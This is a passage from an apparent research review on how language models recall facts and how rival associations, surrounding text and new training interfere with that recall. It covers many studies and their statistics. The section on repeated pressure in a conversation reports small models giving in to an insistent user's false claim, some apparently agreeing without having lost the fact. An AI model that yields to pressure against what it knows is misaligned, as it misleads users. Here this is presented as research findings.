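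The models mostly preferred the more popular meaning of a name. Boeing the company is nearly 1.5 times as popular on Wikipedia as its founder, and no model interpreted "Boeing" as the founder unless the question made that meaning explicit. Models tended to get Disney, Tesla and Versace right, and for these names the person is more popular than the company. The models could describe both meanings, so their errors show a failure to use knowledge they had.

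Names that are abstract words, such as Harmony and Genesis, also had more meanings than place names, with about 80 entries each on Wikipedia's disambiguation pages compared with about 22. The models sorted the abstract names less consistently, which Sedova and colleagues attribute to this greater ambiguity. This hints at a fan effect, but the finding is about how the models grouped names, not how often they answered correctly. The models all date from 2024 or earlier.

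### Near neighbors

Facts about other, similar entities might interfere as well. In *The Price of Meaning*, Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026) looked for this in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using the 14,267 factual questions in the PopQA dataset. For each question, they counted near neighbors, which are Wikipedia texts with similar content by a numerical measure. The model correctly answered every question with fewer than 50 near neighbors. Its accuracy was 25.7% with 50 to 200, 17.0% with 200 to 500, and 11.3% with more than 1,000.

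Ray Barman and colleagues describe this decline as interference in the model's weights, and cite it in support of a theorem about all memories organized by meaning. The first group's score of 100% looks odd, because a small model that gets at most about a quarter of the questions right in the other groups should not be perfect in this one. The paper does not report how many questions each group contained, and a few easy questions could produce a perfect score. Without that group, accuracy still falls, but only from 25.7% to 11.3%.

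They also did not control for the popularity of the entities. Questions with many near neighbors may often concern people such as minor athletes or local politicians, whom Wikipedia describes in similar words. If these people rarely appeared in the training data, that alone could explain the decline, without any interference. If these questions instead tend to concern popular entities, the true effect could be larger than it appears.

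The count of neighbors is also a rough measure. It apparently comes from a sample of 20,000 Wikipedia sentences, not from the model's training text. A sentence counted as a neighbor if its similarity to the question was above 0.4. In a separate test with lists of words, the threshold for the same similarity measure had to be 0.864 to exclude unrelated words. Word and sentence similarities may not be comparable, but the 0.4 threshold probably includes many sentences that could not compete with the answer.

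Even with better controls, the result would be about similarity, not fan. A question about where an obscure footballer was born could have thousands of near neighbors about other footballers, even if the training data contained only one fact about him. Fifty varied facts about one scientist might add few neighbors to a question about her birthplace.

Ray Barman and colleagues also report that in 69% of cases the model gave a specific wrong answer from the right category. They compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, but warn that the comparison is loose. The finding is weak evidence of competition, because a model that never learned where someone was born can still guess a city.

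### Missing facts and failed recall

Interference can explain an error only if the model has stored the right answer. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to try to separate missing facts from failed recall. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words. The model then had to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They counted a fact as stored if the model succeeded in more than half of its attempts at either task.

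To test recall, the researchers left out the passage and asked four short questions, two in each direction. For example, a model might have to say where Oasis played their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To pass, the model had to answer all four correctly in more than half of its attempts. By these standards, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 26% to 34% of them without reasoning first.

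Some of this gap comes from the different standards for storage and recall. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each storage task and each recall question, it would pass at least one of the two storage tasks 99% of the time but all four recall questions only 66% of the time. Real results for the same fact are not independent, so the distortion is probably smaller, but the share of failed recall depends on the scoring rule as well as on the model.

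Calderon and colleagues also compared facts from the most and least viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Pro.

| Measure | Popular pages | Rare pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |

Rare facts were nearly as likely to be stored as common ones, but much less likely to be recalled. This suggests that models fail on obscure entities partly because they do not recall facts they have stored. If popular entities have more facts, a fan effect alone would make those facts harder to recall, so greater exposure or some other advantage must outweigh any such effect. However, page views do not measure how many facts compete, and the grading did not record whether wrong answers were other facts about the same entity.

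Calderon and colleagues propose instead that recall gets harder when a question differs from the text in which the model learned the fact. Consistent with this, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74.0% when the question reversed that order. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were generally no harder than those in the original order, so the models could recognize answers that they failed to produce.

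Letting a model reason before it answers helped most where recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning added 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. Among models built for reasoning, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and far fewer of those they had not stored. Written reasoning helped little with the long streams of updates in the previous section, where the model had to track dozens of current values. With a stored fact, the model can write down related information that acts as further cues.

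The storage test shows that context can help a model recall a stored fact without stating that fact. True passages that stopped before the answer enabled models to produce facts they could not recall from a short question. Calderon and colleagues did not try passages that evoke a rival fact, which would directly test whether true text can also impair recall.

### Damage from new training

Catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erodes old facts in the weights, offers another way to find out which facts disturb each other.

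Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not. Its accuracy on other questions it could already answer peaked at 93%, then dropped by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. When they left out the new facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the loss came from learning new facts rather than from training itself.

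To find out why, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and varied their number and names. Some had citylike names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb42". After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Forgetting rose sharply with the number of new facts when the names were citylike, but there was almost none with random identifiers, even after a million new facts.

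This experiment separates similarity from the number of facts better than any of the comparisons above. If the model had run out of capacity, learning a million facts about random identifiers should also have caused forgetting. But Kaplan and colleagues varied the total number of facts and not the number about each entity, so they did not test fan. Penalizing changes in the model's predictions during training reduced the forgetting from 15 points to about 2, and the model learned the new facts nearly as well.

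Zhang and colleagues used their graph to study which facts a model is most likely to get wrong after it is trained on false ones. They trained four models, with 2 billion to 31 billion parameters, on false replacements such as Lyon for Paris as the capital of France. They then retested facts up to five links from the replaced ones that the model had previously answered correctly. All four models were more likely to get a fact wrong if its answer was also the answer to many other facts.

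Zhang and colleagues measure the popularity of the answer, whereas the fan in a question about Nora Feld is that of her name. Their result might also be explained without competition between facts. The United States is the answer to more facts in the graph than any other entity, so a model may get some of these right by guessing "the United States", and new training could easily change its guesses. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the type of relation may contribute too.

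The claim that updates to popular facts spread more errors has weaker support. Results for the four models were uneven, and one set showed the opposite. In Qwen3.5-9B without any protection, 80.5% of previously correct facts became wrong after updates to popular facts, compared with 85.1% after updates to rare ones. Each figure is based on only ten updates.

Errors this common also may not be spreading from fact to fact. Across all the unprotected updates to Qwen3.5-9B, 93.9% of facts one link away became wrong, as did 74.6% of those five links away. Zhang and colleagues used 50 unrelated questions to check for general damage, but such a small decline with distance suggests that the training disturbed much of the model's factual recall. Penalizing changes to the model's answers on a small set of popular facts reduced the average share that became wrong from 79.8% to 68.0%, compared with 74.7%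 when the penalty used randomly chosen facts.

Zhang and colleagues found that similar spelling explained few of the errors. Pairs of entities with very similar names made up less than 1% of all pairs, though their error rate was higher, at about 64% compared with 35% for the least similar pairs. This need not contradict Kaplan and colleagues, because a model may represent both "Bergadena" and "Milan" as cities even though the names are spelled quite differently.

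### Experiments that could isolate fan

Researchers who train a model from scratch can assign facts at random, as Anderson did with people and places. They often use short biographies of invented people. In one set from *Physics of Language Models* (2024), everyone has the same six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and working city. Training can repeat each fact up to 1,000 times, in varied wording. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses the same kinds of attributes, as does a later *Physics of Language Models* paper (2025), with 100 exposures per person. These experiments control exposure, but they cannot show what happens when a person has more than six facts, because everyone has six.

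No published experiment seems to vary the number of facts per entity while keeping exposure to each fact the same. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) comes close by studying same-subject editing, which changes several facts about one subject in a trained model. According to the paper, these changes may disturb one another. However, the model has already learned other facts about the subject, some more strongly than others.

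Synthetic biographies could provide the missing test. Some people would have 3 facts and others 30, and each fact would appear 100 times in the training data. The names of people with 30 facts would appear 3,000 times instead of 300, which might itself make their facts easier to recall. To control for this, some people with 3 facts would also appear in 2,700 sentences that say nothing about them, such as "The next entry is Nora Feld". In one version, the extra facts would include towns other than the one being asked about, and in another they would be unrelated to towns. Comparing the two would show whether extra facts interfere in general or only when they could be mistaken for the answer.

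## Experiments that set the context against what the model has learned

When a prompt contradicts a fact in a model's weights, the answer shows which source the model followed. Researchers can run this test on any trained model without controlling its training text. They have mostly varied how familiar the entity is and how the prompt is worded, and have rarely varied how many facts the model knows about the entity.

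### False statements about capitals

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) introduced the standard test in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*. They gave models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" and checked whether the answer contained London or Warsaw. Pairing each country with the capitals of all the others produced 62,992 prompts. The models were versions of GPT-2 and Pythia with at most 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia's training text is public, so the researchers could count how often each country and city appeared in it.

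Models gave the stored capital more often when the country was common in the training text, as one would expect if exposure strengthens a fact. They were also less likely to repeat an inserted false capital when that city was common, such as Beijing, than when it was rare, such as Palikir in Micronesia. This is more surprising, since a familiar name should come to mind more easily. One possible reason is that the model already links Beijing to China and to much else, and these links compete with the new one. In ACT-R's terms, "Beijing" has a larger fan than "Palikir", so the inserted fact gets less support from it. But Beijing's link to China is also stronger than Palikir's link to Micronesia, and Yu and colleagues did not separate the effect of the strength of a city's existing links from the effect of their number.

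Larger models kept to the stored answer more often. As size increased, models did so first for the most common countries and then for rarer ones.

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the test on 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, using 218 countries and 47,299 prompts. They also tested five other kinds of fact, including book authors and company founders. On average, models gave the stored capital about 30% of the time. The rank correlation between a model's size and its share of stored answers was 0.48 for capitals and 0.81 for both book authors and company founders.

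The higher correlations partly reflect what the models had learned. Several of the smaller ones had not learned who wrote the books, so the false statement had no stored answer to override. Without the false statement, the smallest Pythia model answered 13% of questions correctly across all six kinds of fact, and the largest answered 53%. Capitals and official languages were much easier, and models with at least 1.4 billion parameters got at least 85% of them right. A false answer about a capital therefore usually overrides a stored one. Size still matters for capitals, but less reliably, with a correlation of only 0.14 among the six Qwen3 models further trained as assistants.

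The effect of country frequency also varied. Most developers do not publish their training data, so Fouilhé and colleagues used how common each country's name is in ordinary text to sort the countries into ten equal groups. The table shows how often some of the models gave the stored capital.

| Model | Rarest group | Fifth group | Most common group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 10.9% | 37.7% | 74.5% |
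| Qwen3-Base 4B | 2.0% | 5.9% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3-Base 14B | 25.3% | 31.8% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 11.4% | 12.6% | 9.3% |

In 17 of the 31 models, the capitals of common countries were clearly harder to override, meaning that the rank correlation was at least 0.3 and the gap between the rarest and most common groups was at least 5 percentage points. Missing knowledge could explain some of the low scores for rare countries, since the capitals that models fail to learn are probably those of rare countries. It is less likely to explain why Pythia 12B's score nearly doubles between the fifth group and the most common one.

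Qwen3 14B almost never gave the stored capital in this test, so frequency could make little difference. But Qwen3-Base 14B gave it for about a quarter of the prompts and showed no trend with frequency either. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that the Qwen3 models may have learned even rare capitals so well that frequency no longer matters. Qwen3's training data contained 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as Pythia's. Alternatively, a name's frequency in ordinary text may be a poor guide to its frequency in Qwen's training data.

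Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, had no consistent effect. For capitals, it raised the share of stored answers by 41.4 points in the Ministral-3 Instruct models and lowered it by 10.0 in Qwen3 and 13.8 in the Ministral-3 reasoning models. For book authors, the share moved about 60 points in opposite directions in the Qwen3 and Ministral-3 Instruct models with 8 billion parameters. All models received plain text without chat formatting and could write only ten tokens. The figures may therefore be a poor guide to how assistants behave in ordinary conversation, especially those that reason before answering.

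### Wording and surrounding text

The wording of the question had a larger effect than anything else Fouilhé and colleagues varied. When the false statement came before a question marked "Q:", Qwen3 14B never preferred the stored capital. It preferred the stored capital 71% of the time when the prompt ended with "The capital of Poland is" instead, and 95% when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The paper's abstract reports an effect of up to 80 percentage points, but the full results include this 95-point difference.

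The false statement was in every prompt, so it had not made the stored capital inaccessible. More likely, the wording affects which task the model carries out. A statement followed by a question resembles a reading exercise, where the correct answer is the one in the text, while "of course" usually introduces common knowledge. Some of the override in the standard test may therefore come from following the apparent instructions rather than from a failure of recall. For the same reason, comparing models using a single wording is risky.

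Strengthening the false statement had a more predictable effect. Stating it twice made every Pythia model choose the false capital in 85% to 97% of cases. Replacing it with a passage of about 120 tokens elaborating on it increased false answers in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points. These results fit the ACT-R illustration, where the outcome depended mostly on the strengths of the target and the new rival.

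Other statements in the context can also weaken the effect of the false one. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted about 128 tokens of text between the false statement and the question, either a passage about plant cells or a list of true statements about the capitals of other countries. The table shows how often four of the seven Pythia models preferred the false capital.

| Model | No inserted text | Plant cells | Other capitals |
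|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 89% | 90% | 49% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 47% | 95% | 34% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 29% | 93% | 41% |
| Pythia 12B | 51% | 62% | 31% |

At all seven model sizes, the list of capitals led to fewer false answers than the passage about plant cells. At every size except 2.8 billion parameters, it also led to fewer false answers than inserting no text. The position of the list also affected the results. With 512 tokens of list, Pythia 1.4B preferred the false capital 29.6% of the time when the whole list followed the false statement, but 7.8% when half the list came before the statement and half after.

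This looks like interference that protects the stored answer. The listed statements share the words "the capital of" with the false one, so they could compete with it for attention. But a list of true capitals might also make the model more likely to recall capitals from its weights, which would produce the same result without competition. The passage about plant cells is also a poor baseline. It greatly increased false answers in some Pythia models, for reasons that remain unclear, but often reduced them in other model families, by up to 38.8 points.

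### Persuasion and susceptibility scores

Counting changed answers misses smaller shifts in a model's probabilities. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, therefore define two scores for a given question about an entity. The persuasion score of a context *c* is

ψ(*c*) = Σₐ *p*(*a* | *c*) ln( *p*(*a* | *c*) / *p*(*a*) )

where *p*(*a* | *c*) is the probability of answer *a* after the model reads *c*, and *p*(*a*) is the average probability of that answer over all the contexts in the test. The entity's susceptibility score is the average persuasion score of those contexts. It is zero if the model gives the same probabilities whatever it reads.

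Suppose one context places Nora Feld in Leeds and another places her in Cork. A model with no other information about her might give 0.9 to the town in the context and 0.1 to the other. Each town then has an average probability of 0.5, and each context has a persuasion score of 0.9 ln(1.8) + 0.1 ln(0.2) = 0.37. Her susceptibility is also 0.37. If the model has a strong stored belief that she lives in Leeds, it might give Leeds 0.9 after the Leeds context and 0.8 after the Cork context. Her susceptibility would then be only 0.01.

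These scores measure how much the answers differ between contexts, regardless of which answer is correct. If every context moved the model to the same false answer, susceptibility would be zero. A high persuasion score doesn't necessarily mean that the model adopted the context's answer. In one Pythia model, contexts whose answer the model adopted had significantly higher persuasion scores than the others for only 59% of fact types with open questions, and 34% with yes-or-no questions.

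Du and colleagues tested six Pythia models on 122 types of fact. For each type, they used 50 real entities, such as the singer Adele, and 50 invented ones. In the model with 6.9 billion parameters, answers about real entities were significantly less susceptible to context for 73 of the 122 types with open questions and 61 with yes-or-no questions. The difference generally grew with model size, and there was no difference in the smallest model.

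This is reasonable evidence that familiarity protects an answer from the influence of context, but weaker evidence that it protects against direct contradiction. Each type of fact had 600 contexts, and only six mentioned any given entity. Those six were usually more persuasive, but the other 594 still counted towards the entity's susceptibility. Part of a familiar entity's advantage could therefore come from the model being less distracted by statements about something else.

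### Mentions that leave the facts unchanged

A true sentence in the context can lead a model to a wrong answer. In *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 correctly placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris, but answered "Chicago" when the context included a true statement that the tower was not in Chicago.

They tested this on 21,919 facts with GPT-2, two versions of Gemma 2B, and Llama 2 7B, all small, older models. For each fact, they inserted a sentence that named a wrong answer without asserting it, and checked whether the wrong answer became more probable than the right one. This happened more often after one such sentence, and more often still as they repeated it up to five times. Naming the right answer had the opposite effect. In one set of questions about the languages people speak, naming a country instead of its language,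 such as "France" for "French", also shifted the answers, so the models were doing more than copying words from the context.

Jiang and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory that uses the words in its context as clues. Each answer has hidden features, and a clue is a word that shares some of them. For Paris, "capital" matches the feature of being a capital, and "France" matches the feature of being French. In their mathematical version, every feature is present or absent. A word that differs from the answer in *d* features appears in that answer's contexts with weight e^(−*d*/β), where β sets how quickly the weight falls as *d* grows. If β is 1, a word that differs in one feature is 2.7 times as likely to appear as one that differs in two.

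A model can predict the answer from such contexts by adding up the clues, without considering word order or the meaning of "not". Jiang and colleagues trained a model with a single attention layer on artificial data of this kind. When they mixed clues for two answers, the model chose the second answer more often as the share of clues for it grew. The ACT-R example in which the word "Cork" supports the wrong fact about Nora Feld works in much the same way. The simulation by Jiang and colleagues shows that adding up clues is enough to produce the effect, but not that full-sized language models recall facts this way.

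Larger models handle "not" better. When Fouilhé and colleagues changed "The capital of Poland is London" to "The capital of Poland is not London", the smallest Pythia model still preferred false answers such as London 97% of the time, compared with 96% before the change. In the largest Pythia model, the share fell from 51% to 9%. The most striking examples from 2024 are therefore partly due to the weakness of the models.

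Somewhat newer models still show a subtler effect. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, found that GPT-2 XL and four Llama models gave a higher probability to any word that had appeared in the context, even a random one. They call this contextual entrainment. The probability could rise by a factor of 10 to 100, but it usually started between 0.00001 and 0.001, so even a hundredfold increase would leave it at 0.1 or less. That is rarely enough to displace an answer the model is confident about.

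True statements about other entities sometimes helped a model answer correctly. Llama 3.1 8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" and "football", but switched to "Spanish" after a sentence about the language of Russia. False statements about other entities had a stronger effect than true ones. For a question about Greece, "Japan is in Africa" promoted "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" promoted "Asia", although neither statement contradicts the correct answer.

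Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended this to whole sentences in 26 models from seven families. Putting a sentence in the context made it more probable as a response, even when it was false. This effect was smaller in larger models, but the context's effect on the probability of other responses was greater. Larger models may therefore repeat the context less but still be affected by it at least as much.

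A sentence in the context can reduce a model's support for the right answer even if it offers no rival answer. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of context in five open models with roughly 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the paper's main example, in which the model has to complete "The capital of Germany is". The numbers are changes in the score for "Berlin", measured before the model converts scores into probabilities.

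| Sentence before the question | Change in Berlin's score |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

A drop of 2.3 in Berlin's score cuts its odds to a tenth of what they were, relative to any answer whose score stays the same. The longer sentence about computers lowered Berlin's score almost as much as the false statement about Munich did, but the false statement is still far more likely to change the answer because it also raises Munich's score.

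This complicates any test of interference. If a true paragraph about Nora Feld's childhood in Cork lowered a model's confidence that she lives in Leeds, the cause could be competition from Cork or just the extra text. A fair test would need a control paragraph of the same length about something unrelated. The true sentences Jiang and colleagues used, such as the one about Chicago, mentioned the wrong answer only to rule it out. None of these studies specifically tested a true statement that links the entity to a plausible wrong answer in another way, such as by naming a former home.

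### Repeated pressure in a conversation

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, tested what happens to a stored fact after a model accepts a false statement from a user who insists on it. They asked eight small open models 1,500 factual questions. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly in two different wordings, which were between 1.5% and 20.9% of the total. A simulated user then argued for a particular false answer over up to four increasingly insistent messages.

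Whenever a model adopted the false answer, the researchers saved the conversation and tested the model again in several ways, including once with that conversation still in its context and once in a new conversation.

| Model | Questions kept | Adopted the false answer | Correct afterwards, same conversation | Correct afterwards, fresh start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 97 | 89.7% | 54.0% | 95.4% |
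| Qwen 3.5 4B | 241 | 82.6% | 93.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 287 | 55.4% | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 97 | 95.9% | 10.8% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 313 | 95.8% | 8.0% | 89.0% |

The models usually recovered in a new conversation, as expected, because a conversation cannot change the weights. The results within the same conversation are more informative. The Qwen models with 4 and 9 billion parameters had just accepted the false answer but mostly returned to the right one when asked again, so they may have been agreeing with the user rather than failing to recall the fact. Llama 3.2 3B rarely recovered while the conversation remained in its context.

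The last two columns also differ in the wording of the question, which could account for some of the gap. Dutta and colleagues therefore ran a controlled version that kept the final question the same, using 46 cases in which Llama 3.2 3B had given in. The model answered 16 correctly with the full conversation, 32 when the context held only its original correct exchange, and 42 when the context held the question and a neutral acknowledgment. The difference between 16 and 42 is significant after correction for multiple tests, but the corresponding differences in the Qwen and DeepSeek models are not.

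A model that does not return to the correct answer may still have stopped endorsing the false one. In an earlier set of 126 cases from five models, with the full conversation in context, the models answered correctly in 68 cases, repeated the false answer in 20, and hedged or declined to answer in 36. Counting all 58 cases without a correct answer as successful manipulation would greatly overstate the manipulation's lasting effect.

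Six larger models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, adopted the false answer much less often, in 4.0% to 21.6% of cases. The researchers ran these models through online services and on a different set of questions, so size may not be the only reason for the difference. The two Gemma 4 models had the lowest rates, and a Qwen 3.8 model had a higher rate than a Qwen 3.6 model of the same size.

Wording again had a large effect. Twelve other wordings of the single-message pressure reduced adoption by an average of 13 to 29 points, depending on the model, compared with the researchers' own wording. Spreading the pressure over several messages instead of putting it all in the last one increased adoption by 27.3 points in Qwen 3.5 4B but had no significant effect in the other two models tested.

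Dutta and colleagues edited saved conversations from three models to test whether social pressure adds anything to a plain false assertion. In Llama 3.2 3B, social pressure led to 14.4 points more false answers than a bare assertion, but the difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.062). The other two models showed no clear effect. They found stronger evidence that it matters whether the conversation endorses the claim. In a separate set of 167 conversations, models gave the false answer in 70 when the history asserted it and in 13 when the history presented it as an unverified quotation.

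The researchers varied how plausible the false answer was, from easy to reject to easy for people to confuse with the truth. More plausible false answers did not reliably succeed more often (*p* = 0.88). This counts somewhat against interference as the main cause, because competition in memory should depend on similarity. However, all the false answers were of the right type, such as a city for a question about a city, so the test did not include very dissimilar false answers.

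Ignoring the conversation is a poor defense. Dutta and colleagues tried a rule that asked the question again in two fresh contexts whenever a model changed its answer, and kept the result only if both answers agreed. This reduced lasting false answers from 2 in 200 to none. But it reduced correct answers after genuine corrections from 163 in 200 to none, because the fresh contexts left out the evidence for the correction.

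### The number of facts a model knows

Most of these experiments cannot show whether a larger fan makes an answer easier to override. Yu et al. and Fouilhé et al. compared common and rare countries, which differ both in how often a model has seen them and in how many facts it knows about them. The comparison between real and invented entities has the same problem, because a model has never seen an invented entity and knows no facts about it. Jiang et al. and Dutta et al. varied neither familiarity nor fan, and Dutta et al. also excluded most weakly learned facts by keeping only questions that a model answered correctly twice.

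Du and colleagues came closest to measuring fan. For each entity, they counted its links of the relevant type in YAGO, a large knowledge graph. For a question about where someone studied, this would be the number of universities linked to that person. If more stored answers made a model easier to sway about an entity, susceptibility should rise with the number of links. Instead, the highest susceptibility scores fell as the number of links rose. But entities with more links are usually more familiar, which could hide an effect of fan. There may also be fewer of them, and the highest score in a small group tends to be lower by chance.

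Fouilhé and colleagues inserted the queried country's Wikipedia description, with the capital removed, between the false statement and the question. If there is a fan effect, these added facts about the country should make the false statement less influential. In the main text of their paper, they report that the description reduced false answers in almost all the Pythia models, but in an appendix they say it had no apparent influence. Even a clear reduction could have another explanation, since a description of Poland contains many clues that point to Warsaw.

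Researchers could settle this with the invented biographies proposed for testing facts in the weights, if they also inserted the same false sentence about each person's home town. They would need to compare changes in log-odds as well as changes in answers, because a larger fan might leave fewer correct answers for the false sentence to change.

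## Measurements inside models: how one association wins

When a model gives a wrong answer, the right answer may be missing from the model, or it may be available but outweighed by a competing one. Researchers can partly determine which is the case by measuring, and then changing, the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer. This requires access to the model's weights, so most of the evidence comes from open models with at most 14 billion parameters.

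### Reading and changing a model's internal state

For every token, a model keeps a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Each layer updates the list, and the final version determines the probabilities of the next token. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from hidden states, such as which of several values is current. If the probe works on examples it was not trained on, the hidden state contains that information, though the model may not use it.

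Researchers can also apply the model's final step to an earlier layer to see which answer scores highest there. Fouilhé and colleagues did this with prompts such as the one that makes London the capital of Poland. In all the model families they tested, the scores of the stored capital and the false one diverged clearly only in the second half of the layers.

To show that a component affects the answer, researchers have to change that component. In component replacement, they run two similar prompts, copy one component's numbers from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes. In *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026) swapped attention keys and values between prompts of equal length that had different answers. Swapping only the values made models answer as if they had been given the other prompt. This fits the usual account of attention, in which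 keys determine which positions a model draws information from and values carry that information.

Head removal is cruder. It sets to zero the output of a head, which is one of the attention operations that run in parallel in a layer. Either kind of change can show that a component matters for a particular set of prompts, but not that it does the same job on other prompts. Almost any damage changes some answers, so researchers also need to compare the result with the effect of removing or replacing random components.

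### The current value is still readable

Guo, Fang and colleagues used all of these methods to study old-value errors. They first gave Qwen2.5-7B short lists in which a variable had two, four or eight old values before its current one. The model made 333 mistakes. In 331 it gave an old value of the right variable, and in the other two it copied a value from elsewhere in the list.

With eight old values, the most recent accounted for 44% of old-value errors, compared with the 12.5% expected if the model picked among them at random. This agrees with what Wang and Sun found for short streams of updates, but not with Chattaraj and Raj's finding that old values came mostly from the start.

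For the internal measurements, Guo and colleagues wrote 1,200 conversations in which a user states and then changes preferences about music, meals and ways of learning. Qwen gave the current preference in 471 of them and an old one in 589. The researchers then trained a probe to pick the current preference out of 21 possibilities, using the final layer's hidden state just before the model answers.

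In the conversations where the models gave an old value, the probe assigned the current value a mean probability of 84.8% for Qwen and 82.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on shuffled labels reached only 3% to 6%, so the probing method alone does not explain the result. In most failures, then, the information needed for the right answer was present in the model when it gave the wrong one.

The current value was a little harder to read in these failures than in correct answers, by about 7 percentage points after adjusting for prompt length. In the much smaller Pythia 160M, the difference was 32 points. Some loss of information may therefore contribute to the failures, especially in small models. But in Qwen and Llama, the pattern looks much more like interference than a weakening of the memory itself.

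### How many weak rivals outweigh a strong target

A simplified model by Guo and colleagues shows how a value can lose while nothing happens to it. The model has one attention layer, and its chance of copying a value equals the attention on that value. If the current value scores Δ above each of *k* equally strong old values, its share of the attention they receive together is

share = 1 / (1 + *k* e^(−Δ))

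The table shows the current value's share when its lead is 2, and the lead it would need to keep the share it has against a single rival.

| Old values | Share with a lead of 2 | Lead needed for a share of 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 4.3 |
| 64 | 0.10 | 6.2 |
| 256 | 0.03 | 7.5 |

The current value always gets about seven times as much attention as any one old value, but eight or more old values together get more than half of the attention. With *k* old values, the log-odds of the current value are Δ − ln(*k*), where Δ is the natural log of that sevenfold ratio. The log-odds therefore fall with the logarithm of the number of old values, as in ACT-R.

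A model can avoid this decline if its lead grows with the number of old values. GPT-5 and Gemini, which passed the simple test with 256 old values, may do this, but they reason before they answer, so they may not have found the current value in a single step of attention.

A more recent value is not guaranteed a higher score either. Many models encode position by rotating queries and keys by angles that depend on the token's position, so the score of an otherwise identical key rises and falls with distance. Guo and colleagues work through a case with a single rotation that repeats every ten positions. If the current value is one position back and the old value is five back, the odds favor the current value by about 6 to 1. If both are five positions further back, the odds favor the old value by about 6 to 1, although their order is the same. Real heads combine many rotations and can favor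 recent text across the distances that matter, but only if they learn to do so.

Diffuse attention in a language model may also be related to interference in people. Readers slow down at a verb when the sentence contains a second noun that could be its subject, because both nouns match the same retrieval cue. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2025), in *If Attention Serves as a Cognitive Model of Human Memory Retrieval*, measured how evenly a language model spread its attention over the earlier words of ten stories and compared this with the reading times of 180 people. People took longer to read words at which the model's attention was more diffuse, even after the researchers accounted for how predictable each word was. The effect was tiny, at 1.8 milliseconds per standard deviation, compared with an average reading time of 335 milliseconds per word. It was 2.9 milliseconds for a model whose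 attention works on phrases as well as words. This is a correlation in sentence reading, which is very different from recalling facts about a person, but it is in the direction that cue-based theories of memory predict.

### Which components change the answer

In Qwen, the old values' share of attention was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model gave an old value than when it answered correctly. In Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was only 1.2 points, which was within the margin of error. Guo and colleagues also compared conversations that changed a value with equally long ones that did not. Changing the value moved attention toward the old one in all five models for which this comparison was reliable, but this happened even when the model answered correctly, so attention measurements alone don't explain the errors.

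Component replacement gives better evidence. For each of 120 prompts that Qwen got wrong, the researchers made a matching prompt that it got right. The matching prompt had the same values in the same places, but its earlier lines assigned them to other variables, so the variable in question had only its current value. The two runs differed in how strongly Qwen favored the current value over the old one. The researchers copied parts of the successful run into the failed one and measured how much of that difference this removed.

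| Part copied from the successful run | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Hidden states in early and middle layers | −0.5% |
| Hidden states in late layers | 78.1% |
| Keys of the old values | 49.2% |
| Key of the current value | −21.3% |
| Query | 11.2% |

The figure for late layers is less informative than it looks, because by then the hidden state reflects whatever answer the model is settling on, and copying it partly copies the answer. Replacing keys is more informative. Replacing the old values' keys closed about half the gap, while replacing the current value's key made matters worse, so the problem lay with the old values rather than the current one. But the replacement keys came from lines about other variables, so this nearly amounts to deleting the old values. The result confirms that the old values compete with the current one, but it doesn't explain why the model failed to tell them apart.

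Pythia 160M is small enough that all 144 of its attention heads can be tested. Guo and colleagues identified the heads that promoted old values in one set of examples and removed them in another. This corrected 38.4% of the old-value errors. Removing random heads from the same layers corrected 8.7% on average, although some random sets reached nearly 30%. In one influential head, the current value received 57% of the attention when the model answered correctly and 8% when it gave an old value. What the head would have passed on from the current value was almost the same in both cases, so the difference was mainly in where the head attended.

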